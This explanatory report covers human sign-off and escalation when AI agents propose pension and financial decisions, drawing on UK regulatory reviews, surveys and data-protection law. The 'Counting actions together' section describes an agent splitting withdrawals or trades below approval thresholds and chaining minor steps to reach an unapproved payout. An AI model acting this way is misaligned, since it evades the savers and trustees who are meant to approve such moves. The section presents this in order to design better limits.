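# Human approval and escalation when AI agents recommend high-stakes financial decisions

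## What an approval step is and who decides about a pension

An approval step is a point where software waits for a person to agree before it continues. Banks have long used such steps for large payments, where one employee enters the instruction and another releases it. Approval steps matter more now that firms connect AI models to accounts, forms and order systems, because the plan to be approved may not have been drawn up by a person. The plan might be to move a saver's pension to another provider, or to sell a tenth of a pension fund's assets. The approver is the person who accepts or rejects it. Their agreement is a sign-off if they have authority over the decision and the agreement is recorded.

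The software that waits for approval is an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that plans steps and can act through other systems, for example by placing an order. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly define agents as compound software systems that include at least one AI model and act within an environment. Sellers use the term more loosely. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, notes that older rules-based workflows are increasingly labelled "agentic" although they involve little real autonomy. A genuine agent determines how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to request human input.

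An action, unlike a recommendation, changes something outside the agent, such as an account balance or an order book. The difference can be small, since a completed transfer form is only a recommendation until a person or system submits it.

Escalation means that the agent hands a decision to a person, or to someone more senior, instead of acting. A developer can build an approval step that applies to every transfer, regardless of how the agent assesses it, whereas escalation usually depends on the agent, or a rule around it, identifying a particular case that a person should decide. Under a standing mandate, by contrast, someone gives permission in advance for a class of actions within stated limits, such as "keep between 50% and 60% of my pot in shares, and don't ask me each time".

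### Who decides about a pension

A defined benefit pension promises an income, usually one that depends on salary and years of service. A defined contribution pension is an invested pot whose value can fall. For the purposes of approval, they differ in who bears the loss from a bad decision. *Pensions in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Hayman, 2024) explains that the sponsor of a defined benefit plan, normally the employer, generally bears the financial risk and the risk that members live longer than expected. In a defined contribution plan, the member bears the risk of running out of money, so the member's contributions and investment choices matter much more.

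Pension scheme members generally have more choices when they bear more of the risk. A UK member with a defined contribution pot decides how much to pay in, whether to leave the money in the scheme's default fund, whether to move the pot elsewhere, and how to draw on it. A defined benefit member has far fewer decisions to make, mainly when to start the pension, how much of it to swap for a lump sum, and whether to exchange the promised pension for a transfer value.

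Trustees are legally responsible for running a scheme in its members' interests. In a defined benefit scheme they set the investment strategy, and in a defined contribution scheme they choose the default fund and the other funds on offer. A personal pension, which a saver takes out directly with a provider, often has no trustee board of this kind. Financial advisers make recommendations to savers, while investment consultants and actuaries make them to trustees. Administrators keep the records, calculate benefits and carry out payments and transfers. They have little say over strategy, but their errors can determine what a member receives. Trustees also delegate, and a fund manager who trades within written limits already works under a standing mandate. The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan* (2026) holds trustees accountable for decisions even when they delegate the work.

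In the first of two invented cases, a woman of 58 has £200,000 in a defined contribution pot with a former employer's scheme. An AI agent on her phone can read her financial accounts, and it advises her to move the whole pot to a cheaper personal pension. She is the approver, and the result affects only her.

The other case concerns a defined benefit scheme with £2 billion of assets. The investment team's AI agent proposes moving 10% of the fund, or £200 million, from shares to government bonds, and the trustees decide as a board whether to approve it. The employer would have to help fill any shortfall, and the members whose income the fund supports never see the request. The switch is a thousand times the size of the saver's transfer, but it involves only a tenth of the fund, while she would be moving her entire pot.

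### From proposal to record

The agent reads the saver's statements and finds that her old scheme charges 0.75% a year, while a new provider would charge 0.45%, a difference of £600 a year on £200,000. It then drafts a transfer proposal that names the provider, the fund and the amount.

The agent then stops and asks for her approval, showing her a screen with the proposed action, some reasons and a way to accept or refuse. Unless she looks elsewhere, she knows only what is on that screen about the decision.

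In the review, she might check whether the old pot carries a guarantee, such as a right to buy a retirement income at a favourable rate. She would lose that guarantee if she transferred the pot, and a comparison of charges would not show it. She might change the plan, refuse it, take it to an adviser, or press "accept" without reading it.

If she agrees, the agent submits the transfer. The old scheme's administrator makes its own checks and sells the investments, then the new provider receives the cash and invests it. This can take weeks, and prices move in the meantime, so the amount that arrives may differ from the amount she approved.

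The record should show what the agent proposed, what appeared on the screen, who agreed and when, and what then happened. Mills makes such records, an explanation of the decision and a clear route for complaints conditions of any later challenge. If the provider records only the time of approval, nobody can later establish whether the saver knew about the guarantee.

The trustees' switch passes through the same stages but involves more people. The investment team turns the agent's analysis into a paper, an investment consultant comments on it, the board discusses it and records its decision in the minutes, and a fund manager trades over several days. Hayman describes pension governance as a joint process among sponsors, trustees, investment managers, actuaries and lawyers. The agent's original output may be two documents earlier than the one the board signs.

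### Five roles for the human

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. Its seven recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider and are not rules. The review sorts uses of AI by the role left to the human, using five roles from Feng and colleagues.

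| Role of the human | What the agent does | The saver's £200,000 pot | The trustees' £2bn scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Explains the charges on her statement | Summarises an actuary's report |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | Builds a retirement budget with her | Works through the case for fewer shares with the investment team |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Draws up a transfer plan and asks how much risk she will accept | Designs several asset mixes and asks the trustees for their priorities |
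| Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | Completes the transfer form and waits for her yes | Prepares the £200m of orders and waits for sign-off |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Shifts money between her funds and notifies her | Rebalances within a set range while the trustees read reports |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. Software that can only run pension projections, but runs them overnight without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can sell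 every fund in a pension pot, but must ask before each sale, has high agency and low autonomy. An approval step is therefore something people choose to include or remove, and need not be a sign of weak software that will disappear as models improve.

The role name "consultant" needs care because it can refer to either the AI or the human. In the executive summary of Mills, the consultant is the AI, which compares options and makes recommendations, but in the body of the review it is the human, who offers guidance while the AI leads. The confusion predates the review. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists two scales that use the term in nearly opposite ways: on one, the AI is a consultant that plays a substantive part only when a person invokes it, while on the other, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative over long stretches of work. Trustees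 whose supplier offers "consultant-level" AI should ask whether the consultant is the AI or the human.

The meanings of "approver" differ more widely. In one of the review's illustrations, an agent switches a customer's savings and the customer authorises each step. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels, the agent turns to the approver only in specified risk scenarios. Somebody therefore has to list those scenarios, and the approver is in practice an observer for any action the list omits.

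Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

### What agents do in 2026

Most AI agents in live use at UK retail firms by July 2026 had little autonomy. The Mills review found that people mostly remained operators or collaborators in early deployments, and that customer support was the most common public-facing use. Agents had more autonomy in software development, where coding agents already let developers act as consultants or approvers. Some firms also told the review that they had several agents working together on internal processes.

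Figures for agents are harder to interpret. More than half of the industry respondents that Mills cites were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which had barely appeared in surveys two years earlier. That figure does not distinguish a trial with a dozen staff from a product open to every customer. According to the review, most deployment remained limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own AI agents, which carry out trading strategies with real money using criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card. Mills calls regular delegation of consequential financial decisions in the UK "uncertain".

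Pensions are further behind. The Pensions Regulator reports that schemes and providers use AI to answer members' questions, model retirement outcomes, automate routine administration and detect fraud. It classes AI agents as an emerging technology and calls their potential impact on the pension system highly uncertain. It gives no example of an agent that transfers pension pots or reallocates a scheme's assets, so both invented cases are somewhat more advanced than the practice it documents.

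A much stronger claim, that AI use is universal, comes from a 2026 member survey by the Society of Pension Professionals (SPP), a trade body. Marchant (2026), in *SPP*, a news report for the trade title Corporate Adviser, reported that 100% of respondents used AI, up from 87% a year earlier. The Pensions Regulator then repeated that the survey "suggests universal use". The SPP's published material left out the response counts, but CFI.co obtained them for *SPP AI Governance Framework*, a magazine article. Only 26 of 88 corporate members had replied, and 32 the year before, so each firm accounts for nearly four percentage points of the 2026 result. Since 87% of 32 is about 28 firms, the number reporting AI use seems to have fallen slightly while the percentage rose to 100. CFI.co still thinks the claim is very likely right, because AI now arrives inside software that firms already own. That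 is plausible, but it also makes the figure nearly useless as a guide to the use of agents, since a firm with an AI feature in its email counts the same as one whose software moves money.

### How much people say they would delegate

The best evidence on savers comes from *AI Consumer Research*, a survey by the consultancy Yonder for the Mills Review. Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults online in April 2026, all of whom had a day-to-day bank account. Each respondent saw one of five imagined services (moving money between accounts, switching products, insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing) in three versions with increasing autonomy, and said how likely they would be to use it if it were available now.

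| Group | AI recommends | AI acts, asking permission each time | AI acts alone on pre-set instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| People who have used AI | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 29% | 24% | 14% |
| Shown the saving and investing service | 34% | 28% | 20% |

Removing the permission request reduces support by ten points, compared with six points for letting the AI act at all. The pattern is stronger among people of the hypothetical saver's age, and fewer than one in four of them would use even the version that asks permission.

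Mills presents the 20% as one in five adults being open to AI making decisions for them, but only 4% said they would definitely use such a service. Another 16% said they probably would, and 41% said they definitely would not. Respondents had only read about these services. The review also says demand is strongest for complex matters such as debt advice, pensions and investments, but that applies to a different question, about using AI for help. Yonder found that around a third of people who had shopped for a pension or an investment in the past year had used AI to help, and across all financial products that help was mostly summaries and suggestions. Among the five services that would let AI make decisions, insurance was the most popular, and saving and investing did no better than average. None of the five involved transferring a pension pot.

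People were also unsure what redress they would have if AI advice went wrong. When Yonder asked what they could do after taking investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress. Another 21% chose at least one protection that does not apply, compared with 41% among those who already use AI for their personal finances.

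## Which financial decisions should need a human sign-off

Savers who have no route to redress need someone to catch a mistake before the money moves. But an agent that asked about every small adjustment would save its user very little work, so a person should not have to approve everything. Seven features of a decision give a reason to ask: no one can undo it, it is large relative to the person's or scheme's resources, an error would stay hidden for a long time, it gives up a guarantee or legal right, it sends money to a new recipient, someone behind the agent profits if the person approves it, or it departs from the purpose the person gave.

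### Seven reasons to ask

Reversibility comes first because sign-off is most valuable when nobody can repair the mistake. Some decisions are only partly reversible. If an agent wrongly sells a share fund on Monday, the saver can buy it back on Thursday, but at Thursday's price and with a second set of dealing costs. An annuity, which exchanges savings for an income for life, usually has a short cancellation period, after which the saver cannot get her savings back. Useful measures of reversibility are the cost of restoring the saver's original position, who would pay it, and how long she would have that option.

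The size of a potential loss matters mainly in relation to the resources that would have to absorb it. A payment of £5,000 is 2.5% of the 58-year-old saver's £200,000 pot and one part in 400,000 of the £2 billion scheme. Even the pot may be the wrong measure. If she also has a defined benefit pension that covers her bills, she can bear a loss that would be serious for someone with the same pot and only the state pension. An agent with access to a single account cannot tell those two people apart, so whoever sets the limit has to account for their other resources.

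Letting an agent act and correcting it later only works if somebody notices the error. A landlord will complain within days about a wrong payment, but pension errors can take decades to come to light. The Pensions Regulator says that when savers rely on general-purpose AI tools, the effects may take longer to appear and can compound. If an agent moved the saver's £200,000 into a fund that charges half a percentage point a year more than an equivalent one, the extra cost in the first year would be about £1,000, which she could easily miss among ordinary market movements. By the age of 67, if the investments grew by 5% a year before the extra charge, she would be about £13,000 short.

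Guarantees and legal rights need their own criterion because the account balance often does not show their value. The transfer the saver's agent proposed would save her £600 a year in charges. But if her old pot carried the right to an annuity paying 9% of its value when the market offered 7%, that right would be worth £4,000 a year to her for life. Some members also have a protected pension age or a protected lump sum, which they can lose by transferring. The 2026 Budget included plans to let members keep these in more circumstances, but gave no start date, according to Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Brief* (2026).

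Payments to a new recipient need a human check, whatever the amount, because a fraudster's account is nearly always new to the victim. Pensions Age's *SPP launches AI governance framework for pension schemes* reports that the SPP, the pensions trade body, urges trustees to seek assurance that their providers can resist deepfake impersonation, cloned voices and fraudulent instructions. An agent that reads email can pick up a fraudulent instruction without any person seeing it. Exempting small sums increases the risk, because a first payment of £50 makes the fraudster a known recipient.

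Conflicts of interest affect both whether a human should sign off and who that should be. A provider's agent may recommend that provider's own fund, and an investment consultant's software may favour a service the consultant sells. In either case, approval by the firm's own staff adds little protection. The approver should be the saver or someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision.

The last criterion, departure from purpose, covers actions that no other criterion would flag. Suppose a saver asks an agent to lower her charges, and it finds a cheaper fund that holds more shares. The switch may be small and easy to reverse, but it adds risk she didn't ask for. A standing mandate should cover only what she had in mind when she granted it.

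It is safer to require human sign-off whenever an action is permanent, gives up a right, involves a new recipient or a conflict, or departs from its intended purpose, and to set thresholds for its size and for how long an error could stay hidden. If a firm instead added up scores for all the criteria, five reassuring scores could outweigh the permanent loss of a guarantee. For actions near a threshold, a developer can weigh the disruption of asking a person against the expected harm from a mistake. An action that raises none of these concerns can go ahead and be reported afterwards.

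For a few decisions, the agent can gather the documents but should not give the approver a recommendation. These are decisions where the approver could check the agent's answer only by making the whole judgement again, from evidence such as a medical report or a conversation about family. A recommendation saves no work there, and it may sway the approver towards agreeing.

### Eleven decisions

The outcomes below apply if the agent works correctly most of the time and the person has given it a clear purpose. "Act and report" means the agent acts under a standing mandate and tells the person what it did.

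| Decision | What weighs most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing within a set band | Cheap to reverse; the person has already chosen the band | Act and report |
| Raising contributions by 1% of pay, up to a ceiling | She can stop future payments, though money already paid in stays locked until pension age | Act and report, after notice |
| Switching a saver's funds | Her risk may change, and prices move before she can switch back | Ask first |
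| Moving a defined contribution pot to another provider | Possible loss of a guarantee; the new provider may be paying for the agent | Ask first |
| Paying a pension into a new bank account | New recipient; money hard to recover | Ask first |
| Making a large withdrawal | Tax, and limits on paying the money back in | Ask first |
| Buying an annuity | Permanent once the cancellation period ends | Ask first |
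| Changing a beneficiary | New recipient; an error may surface only after death | Ask first |
| Changing a scheme's investment strategy | Size; slow errors; thousands of members affected | Ask first, and ask the whole trustee board |
| Giving up a defined benefit pension | Permanent loss of a promised income | Leave to people |
| Deciding an ill-health pension | Medical judgement, health data and a life-changing result | Leave to people |

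Asking a saver for approval may do little to help her if she wants to switch funds in a falling market, because she may be panicking. The Pensions Regulator expects trustees of defined contribution schemes to have a plan for communicating quickly with members in a downturn, to reduce the risk of poor decisions, according to the weekly edition of A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026). A frightened saver's sign-off would record her consent without improving her choice, so a day's wait or a phone call would probably help more.

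A member can normally change her pension beneficiary whenever she likes, but a mistake may not come to light until she dies, and only she could have corrected it. The stakes also rise in April 2027, when most pension benefits come within the scope of inheritance tax, as A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) explains. The choice of beneficiary may then affect the tax bill as well as who gets the money.

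Giving up a defined benefit pension needs a stricter rule than "ask first" because a good answer depends on the member's health, her family and how she would cope with a bad decade in the markets. This holds even though she has to agree in any case and UK law already makes many members take regulated advice before they transfer. An agent can obtain the transfer value and list the benefits she would lose, but it should not draft an acceptance for her to approve.

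The SPP also considers automated decisions unlikely to be appropriate for ill-health pensions, because these cases combine sensitive data, medical judgement and serious financial consequences. Even precise rules can require judgement. From 2027, according to Mayer Brown, a serious ill-health lump sum will depend on whether the member can reasonably be expected to die within the next 12 months, which a doctor will still have to forecast. Delay is cruel in such a case, so there is a strong argument for letting an agent chase missing medical reports while people make the decision.

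### The Society of Pension Professionals' risk tiers

The SPP's *Governance in the Age of AI*, published on 29 July 2026, asks schemes to classify each use of AI as low, medium or high risk. CFI.co explains that the rating depends on what would happen if the output were wrong, regardless of how the technology works. High-risk uses include outputs that directly affect members' benefits or advice, and these call for enhanced governance and robust validation, according to Actuarial Post's *SPP launches AI Governance Framework for Pensions Industry*. The tiers are also meant to work across very different settings. The law firm Burness Paull's *AI perspectives on pitfalls and possibilities for pension schemes* lists everyday business use by schemes, employers and administrators; investment management; and members' own use of public AI tools.

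Sorting by consequence is sensible, because a simple formula that miscalculates pensions needs more control than a sophisticated model that tidies up meeting notes. But the tiers apply to uses, and an approval step needs a rule for individual actions. One administration agent might answer a question about office hours and change a member's bank details a minute later. "Investment management" covers both a £20,000 rebalancing trade and a £200 million switch. If a scheme gives the whole agent a single tier, it will either hold up small actions with unnecessary approvals or allow large ones with too little review.

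The SPP is more specific about automated decisions, which Pensions Age reports could need extra safeguards where they affect benefit entitlement, calculations, personalised retirement communications, the suspension of payments, or the order in which staff deal with cases. The order of cases is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve refusing a claim, but a bereaved family whose claim is placed last may wait months for money.

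Trustees should also define in advance which AI incidents must come to them directly and which the administrator can handle, according to the SPP's advice as summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *SPP paper on "Governance in the Age of AI"* (2026). A scheme needs these thresholds for escalating problems after they occur as well as thresholds for seeking approval beforehand. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the SPP's paper has no official status. The paper also says little about agents. According to CFI.co, it mentions only in passing the systems that start a rebalancing or trigger a payment run.

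### Counting actions together

A limit on each action does little if the agent can keep acting. If the saver lets her agent withdraw up to £10,000 at a time without asking, it can empty her £200,000 pot in twenty withdrawals without exceeding the limit. Similarly, if the trustees allow trades of up to 1% of the fund, or £20 million, at a time, the agent can complete the £200 million switch in ten trades without the board's approval.

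An agent can keep transactions below the approval threshold without being dishonest. Traders routinely break large orders into smaller ones to avoid moving the price against themselves. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks without interruption may also settle on amounts that happen to fall below the threshold.

A monthly cap only slows the problem down. Under a cap of £20 million a month, the trustees' switch would still be complete in ten months. A percentage cap has a further flaw, because the base shrinks as the money leaves. If the saver's agent withdraws the full 5% allowed of the remaining pot each month, she has only 54% of her original pot after a year, ignoring investment growth. About £92,000 has gone, though no withdrawal exceeded £10,000.

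Approval limits work better when they measure how far the agent has moved from the last position a person approved. For withdrawals, the agent adds the new request to any payments still in progress and everything it has taken out since the last sign-off, then checks whether the total exceeds the limit. For investments, it compares the mix a trade would produce with the mix the trustees approved. If they approved 60% in shares with two percentage points of leeway, the agent must get approval before its trades take shares below 58%, whether it gets there in one trade or forty. The total amount traded needs its own cap, because an agent that repeatedly buys and sells the same fund can return to the approved mix while running up dealing costs.

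The running total also has to cover all agents acting for the same owner of the money, because two agents with a £10,000 limit each could otherwise move £20,000 between them. It has to include different kinds of action too, because an agent can reach a serious result through steps that look minor separately. For example, it might sell a fund for cash, change the bank details on file and then pay out the cash. Checked separately, each step might not trigger a sign-off, because the sale is reversible, the change of details moves no money and the payment goes to an account already on file. The agent should present all three steps as one decision before it takes any of them, and only the approver should be able to reset the running total.

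Counting related orders together can also reduce the number of approval requests. Once the board has approved the £200 million switch, the fund manager can place hundreds of orders under that one approval. The limits need an emergency route, such as a small committee that can meet the same day, for when pension schemes must raise cash within days, as many did in the 2022 gilt crisis.

### Sign-off for every material decision, or delegation within limits

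Pension bodies mostly lean towards human sign-off. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *PASA publish guidance on AI use*, the Pensions Administration Standards Association (PASA) recommends that trustees have someone review all decision-making, and describes AI systems as tools to augment people, not replace them. The Pensions Regulator took a similar view in the guidance that followed its AI plan. According to Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026), AI should support trustees' judgement, and trustees should remember that its output can look convincing even when it is wrong.

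Pension scheme members also want a person involved. Burges Salmon (2026) and the administrator Local Pensions Partnership Administration surveyed 1,690 of them. Only 2% said they would be comfortable with AI making pension decisions about them without human review, and 61% said they never would be. With human oversight before the decision took effect, nearly 23% were comfortable now and another 46% or so thought they could be in future. This gap is much wider than the ten points between Yonder's versions with and without a permission request, but Yonder asked about services people might choose for themselves, while this survey asked about decisions a scheme makes about its members. Neither result shows whether the human reviewer would catch mistakes.

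Reviewing every decision would take too much staff time. A scheme that pays 50,000 pensioners each month makes 600,000 payments a year. Checking each payment for one minute would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, and nearly all the payments would be the same as the previous month's. Limiting review to "material" decisions solves this only if the scheme defines what counts as material, which requires criteria like the seven above.

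Business in the Community's *AI and Ethics, Governance & Strategy* accepts that human review provides important safeguards but calls review of every output "neither practical nor proportionate" in complex, real-time settings. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the Pensions Regulator also says oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so a narrow administrative tool may need lighter controls than a system that deals with members or is integral to trustees' decisions.

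CFI.co argues that an agent should have a defined mandate, a named owner, a record of what it did and why, and a person with the authority to stop it. It argues this partly because data-protection rules leave a gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, has drafted a test of meaningful human involvement for decisions about individuals. The test does not apply to an agent that rebalances a fund, because the agent makes no decision about any particular person. Its mistakes could still reduce what thousands of people receive, so the limits that trustees write themselves matter more for that kind of agent.

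The weak point of any mandate is what its author failed to foresee. If trustees list the actions that need approval, as in the TrustX scheme, the agent is free to do anything they forgot. If they instead list what the agent may do, it has to ask before doing anything else. This produces more false alarms, especially in the first months, but an unnecessary question takes only a few minutes to answer, and trustees can widen the mandate as they learn which requests they always grant. With this kind of mandate, delegation is better than universal review for cheap, reversible and familiar actions. The case for universal review is strongest for actions already marked "ask first" in the table.

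### The inertia argument

Some economists' findings suggest a different objection, that an approval requirement meant to protect savers can harm them because people put things off. A sound proposal to save more or pay less may sit unanswered for years, and the saver loses money in the meantime.

The best-known evidence is *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), a study of a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace pension, unless they opted out. Previously, employees had to sign up. Participation was 86% among people hired under automatic enrolment and 49% among those hired in the year before the change. A substantial share of the automatically enrolled also kept both the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default investment, a cautious money market fund. Few earlier recruits had chosen that combination.

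Far more people joined the plan when they no longer had to say yes, but the same inertia then kept many of them at a low contribution in a low-growth fund. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), the economists reported simulations in which default behaviour could lead to lower total savings after only a few years than a plan that required an active decision. An agent that acts without asking could likewise leave a saver with less if its first choice is mediocre and she never reviews it.

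Later work has also lowered estimates of the benefit. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies encouraged people to do, gave an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. The gain fell to 0.6% once they allowed for job changes, lost employer contributions, withdrawals and people who opted out of increases. The four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment also averaged 0.6%, or about $300 a year on a salary of $50,000. Nine firms is a small sample, and the economists caution that a more representative one could give a different figure, although larger datasets show similar losses.

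Part of the reason is that people who weren't automatically enrolled tended to catch up by raising their contributions faster than those who were. Choi and colleagues also cite Taha Choukhmane's analysis of 46 plans, which estimated that, among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year. On this evidence, having to opt in often delayed saving rather than preventing it. Delay can still be expensive, especially when an employer would have matched the contributions.

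Automatic contribution increases are the closest parallel to a standing mandate, because the contribution keeps rising unless the employee objects. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly measured this before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues measured acceptance when the increases were due and found that, across 21 plans, an average of 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment firm Vanguard. Employees' silence beforehand was a poor guide to what they wanted once the deduction was due. An agent that raises contributions should therefore give notice of each increase and not treat one agreement as permanent.

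In the UK, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income. This looks more favourable, but over the same period the employer's contribution, which workers lose by opting out, rose from 1% to 3%, so staying in became more valuable as well as more expensive.

A larger difficulty in applying this evidence to AI agents is that people design and approve automatic enrolment before it affects anyone's pay. Legislators and employers choose one default for everyone, and workers can leave it. The evidence supports standing mandates for simple saving decisions, but it doesn't cover an agent that picks a different provider for each saver and moves their savings without asking.

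Human sign-off is worth the delay for the saver's own transfer. Each month of delay costs her £50 in higher charges. If the old pot carries the guarantee described earlier, a wrong transfer costs her £4,000 a year for life, and each year's loss equals 80 months of delay. Choi and colleagues call job changes a key weakness of the US retirement savings system, and found that employees who left cashed out 42% of their 401(k) balances. They suggest, among other remedies, making savings from previous jobs harder to withdraw.

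Designers of an approval step have to decide what happens when nobody answers. For a small increase in contributions, the agent can give a month's notice and go ahead unless the saver objects. For a transfer, a withdrawal or a new recipient, silence should count as a refusal, and the agent should send a reminder that includes the cost of the delay.

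## What the law asks of the person who signs

The legal weight of an approver's answer depends on who gives it and whose money is involved. The saver who approves her own transfer owes no duty to anyone else, while the trustees who approve the £200 million switch owe duties to every member of the scheme. If an administrator's employee approves an AI system's recommendation to stop someone's pension, the quality of her review may determine whether the decision legally counts as human or automated.

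Some texts on human review are binding law, and others are guidance, in which a regulator explains how it reads the law or what it considers good practice. Ignoring guidance is not normally an offence in itself, but a regulator or court may use the guidance as evidence of what a careful person would have done.

| Text | Whom it covers | Force in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that automate decisions about people | Binding |
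| Guidance on automated decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | The same organisations | Draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Law, but its duties do not apply yet |
| Pensions Act 1995 and trust law | UK trustees | Binding |
| The Pensions Regulator's AI plan and AI guidance | UK trustees and scheme managers | Guidance |
| Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Staff of UK financial firms, above all senior ones | Binding |
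| ERISA, the US law on workplace pensions | People who run or advise US workplace plans | Binding |
| 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokers | US brokers | Commentary on binding rules |

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Until February 2026, UK law prohibited organisations from leaving significant decisions about people entirely to machines, with a few exceptions. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) explains that they may now do so if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on and challenge it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. The prohibition still applies, with some exceptions, to decisions that use special category data, such as health records.

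According to the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026), the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human was meaningfully involved. A token approval does not count as meaningful involvement.

Suppose an administrator's AI system compares members' records with death notices and recommends stopping a pension. An employee has to approve each recommendation. On the ICO's reading, the decision counts as human only if she does so before the payments stop, while she can still change the outcome. If a colleague restores the pension after the pensioner rings to say she is alive, the original decision is still an automated one. The involvement of the people who designed the system doesn't make it human either, because they did that work long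 before this pensioner's case arose.

The employee also needs discretion and authority to alter the result. Her authority would be doubtful if she could approve a recommendation alone but needed her manager's permission to reject one. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, such as its tendency to confuse people who share a name and a birth year. She should also take into account the data behind the recommendation, here the death notice and the member's file, so a screen showing only "94% match" would not be enough.

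The ICO expects a person to apply these criteria to every decision. If the system stops 2,000 pensions a year and staff check one in ten, the other 1,800 decisions have had no human involvement, however carefully staff checked the 200. Spot checks help find faults in the system, but they don't change the legal status of the decisions nobody checked.

In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This case is easy because anyone can read a list of arrival times. The ICO acknowledges that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge complex profiling, and tells organisations to consider how heavily a decision relies on such profiling. It says organisations "must" make the involvement active and timely, but only that the reviewer "should" have the authority, training and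 data described above, and that the organisation "should" keep a record of what the reviewer did.

A decision that fails the test can still be lawful, but the organisation must give the pensioner the safeguards for automated decisions. An administrator may reasonably choose to provide those safeguards instead of paying staff to review every case. The worst arrangement is a token approval that the administrator treats as a human decision, because it takes staff time, catches few errors, and may lead the administrator to withhold safeguards the pensioner is entitled to. The choice is narrower for an ill-health pension because the decision uses health data. An organisation can automate it only with the member's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and a substantial public interest condition also applies.

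In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The pensions trade body's July framework sets much the same standard as the ICO. Business News Wales' *Society of Pension Professionals Launches AI Governance Framework for Pensions Industry* summarises the framework's standard as qualified reviewers with real authority to evaluate and alter outcomes.

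The final version of the ICO's guidance is late. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO indicated that the final text would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Mayer Brown was still calling it a draft on 27 November. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should follow the final guidance, probably in 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and so will the ICO when it enforces the law.

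Neither text deals specifically with agents, and the ICO is still collecting evidence on them. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, describes a call for evidence that closed on 20 November. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, has already said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

### When the score is already the decision

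A person can sign after the real decision has been made elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the lending decision.

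The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The bank could not explain the score because it had never seen the calculation. SCHUFA could, but if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain the score to the applicant.

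The same reasoning could apply to the supplier of the system that looks for dead pensioners. If an administrator in an EU country stopped payments whenever the supplier's score passed 80, the supplier might legally have made the decision, even if an employee's name was on each case. The penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22, the provision at issue in SCHUFA.

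The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and how often staff agree with a system is an imperfect guide. If the system is right 98 times in 100, a careful reviewer will also agree with it about 98 times. How she handles the two cases it gets wrong, and whether she had the information to recognise them, are better indications.

UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. The UK has also since replaced the article the Court was interpreting. However, the ICO's draft takes a similar view, defining a decision broadly enough to include a conclusion that influences what someone does next, which could cover a supplier's score.

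### What the EU AI Act requires

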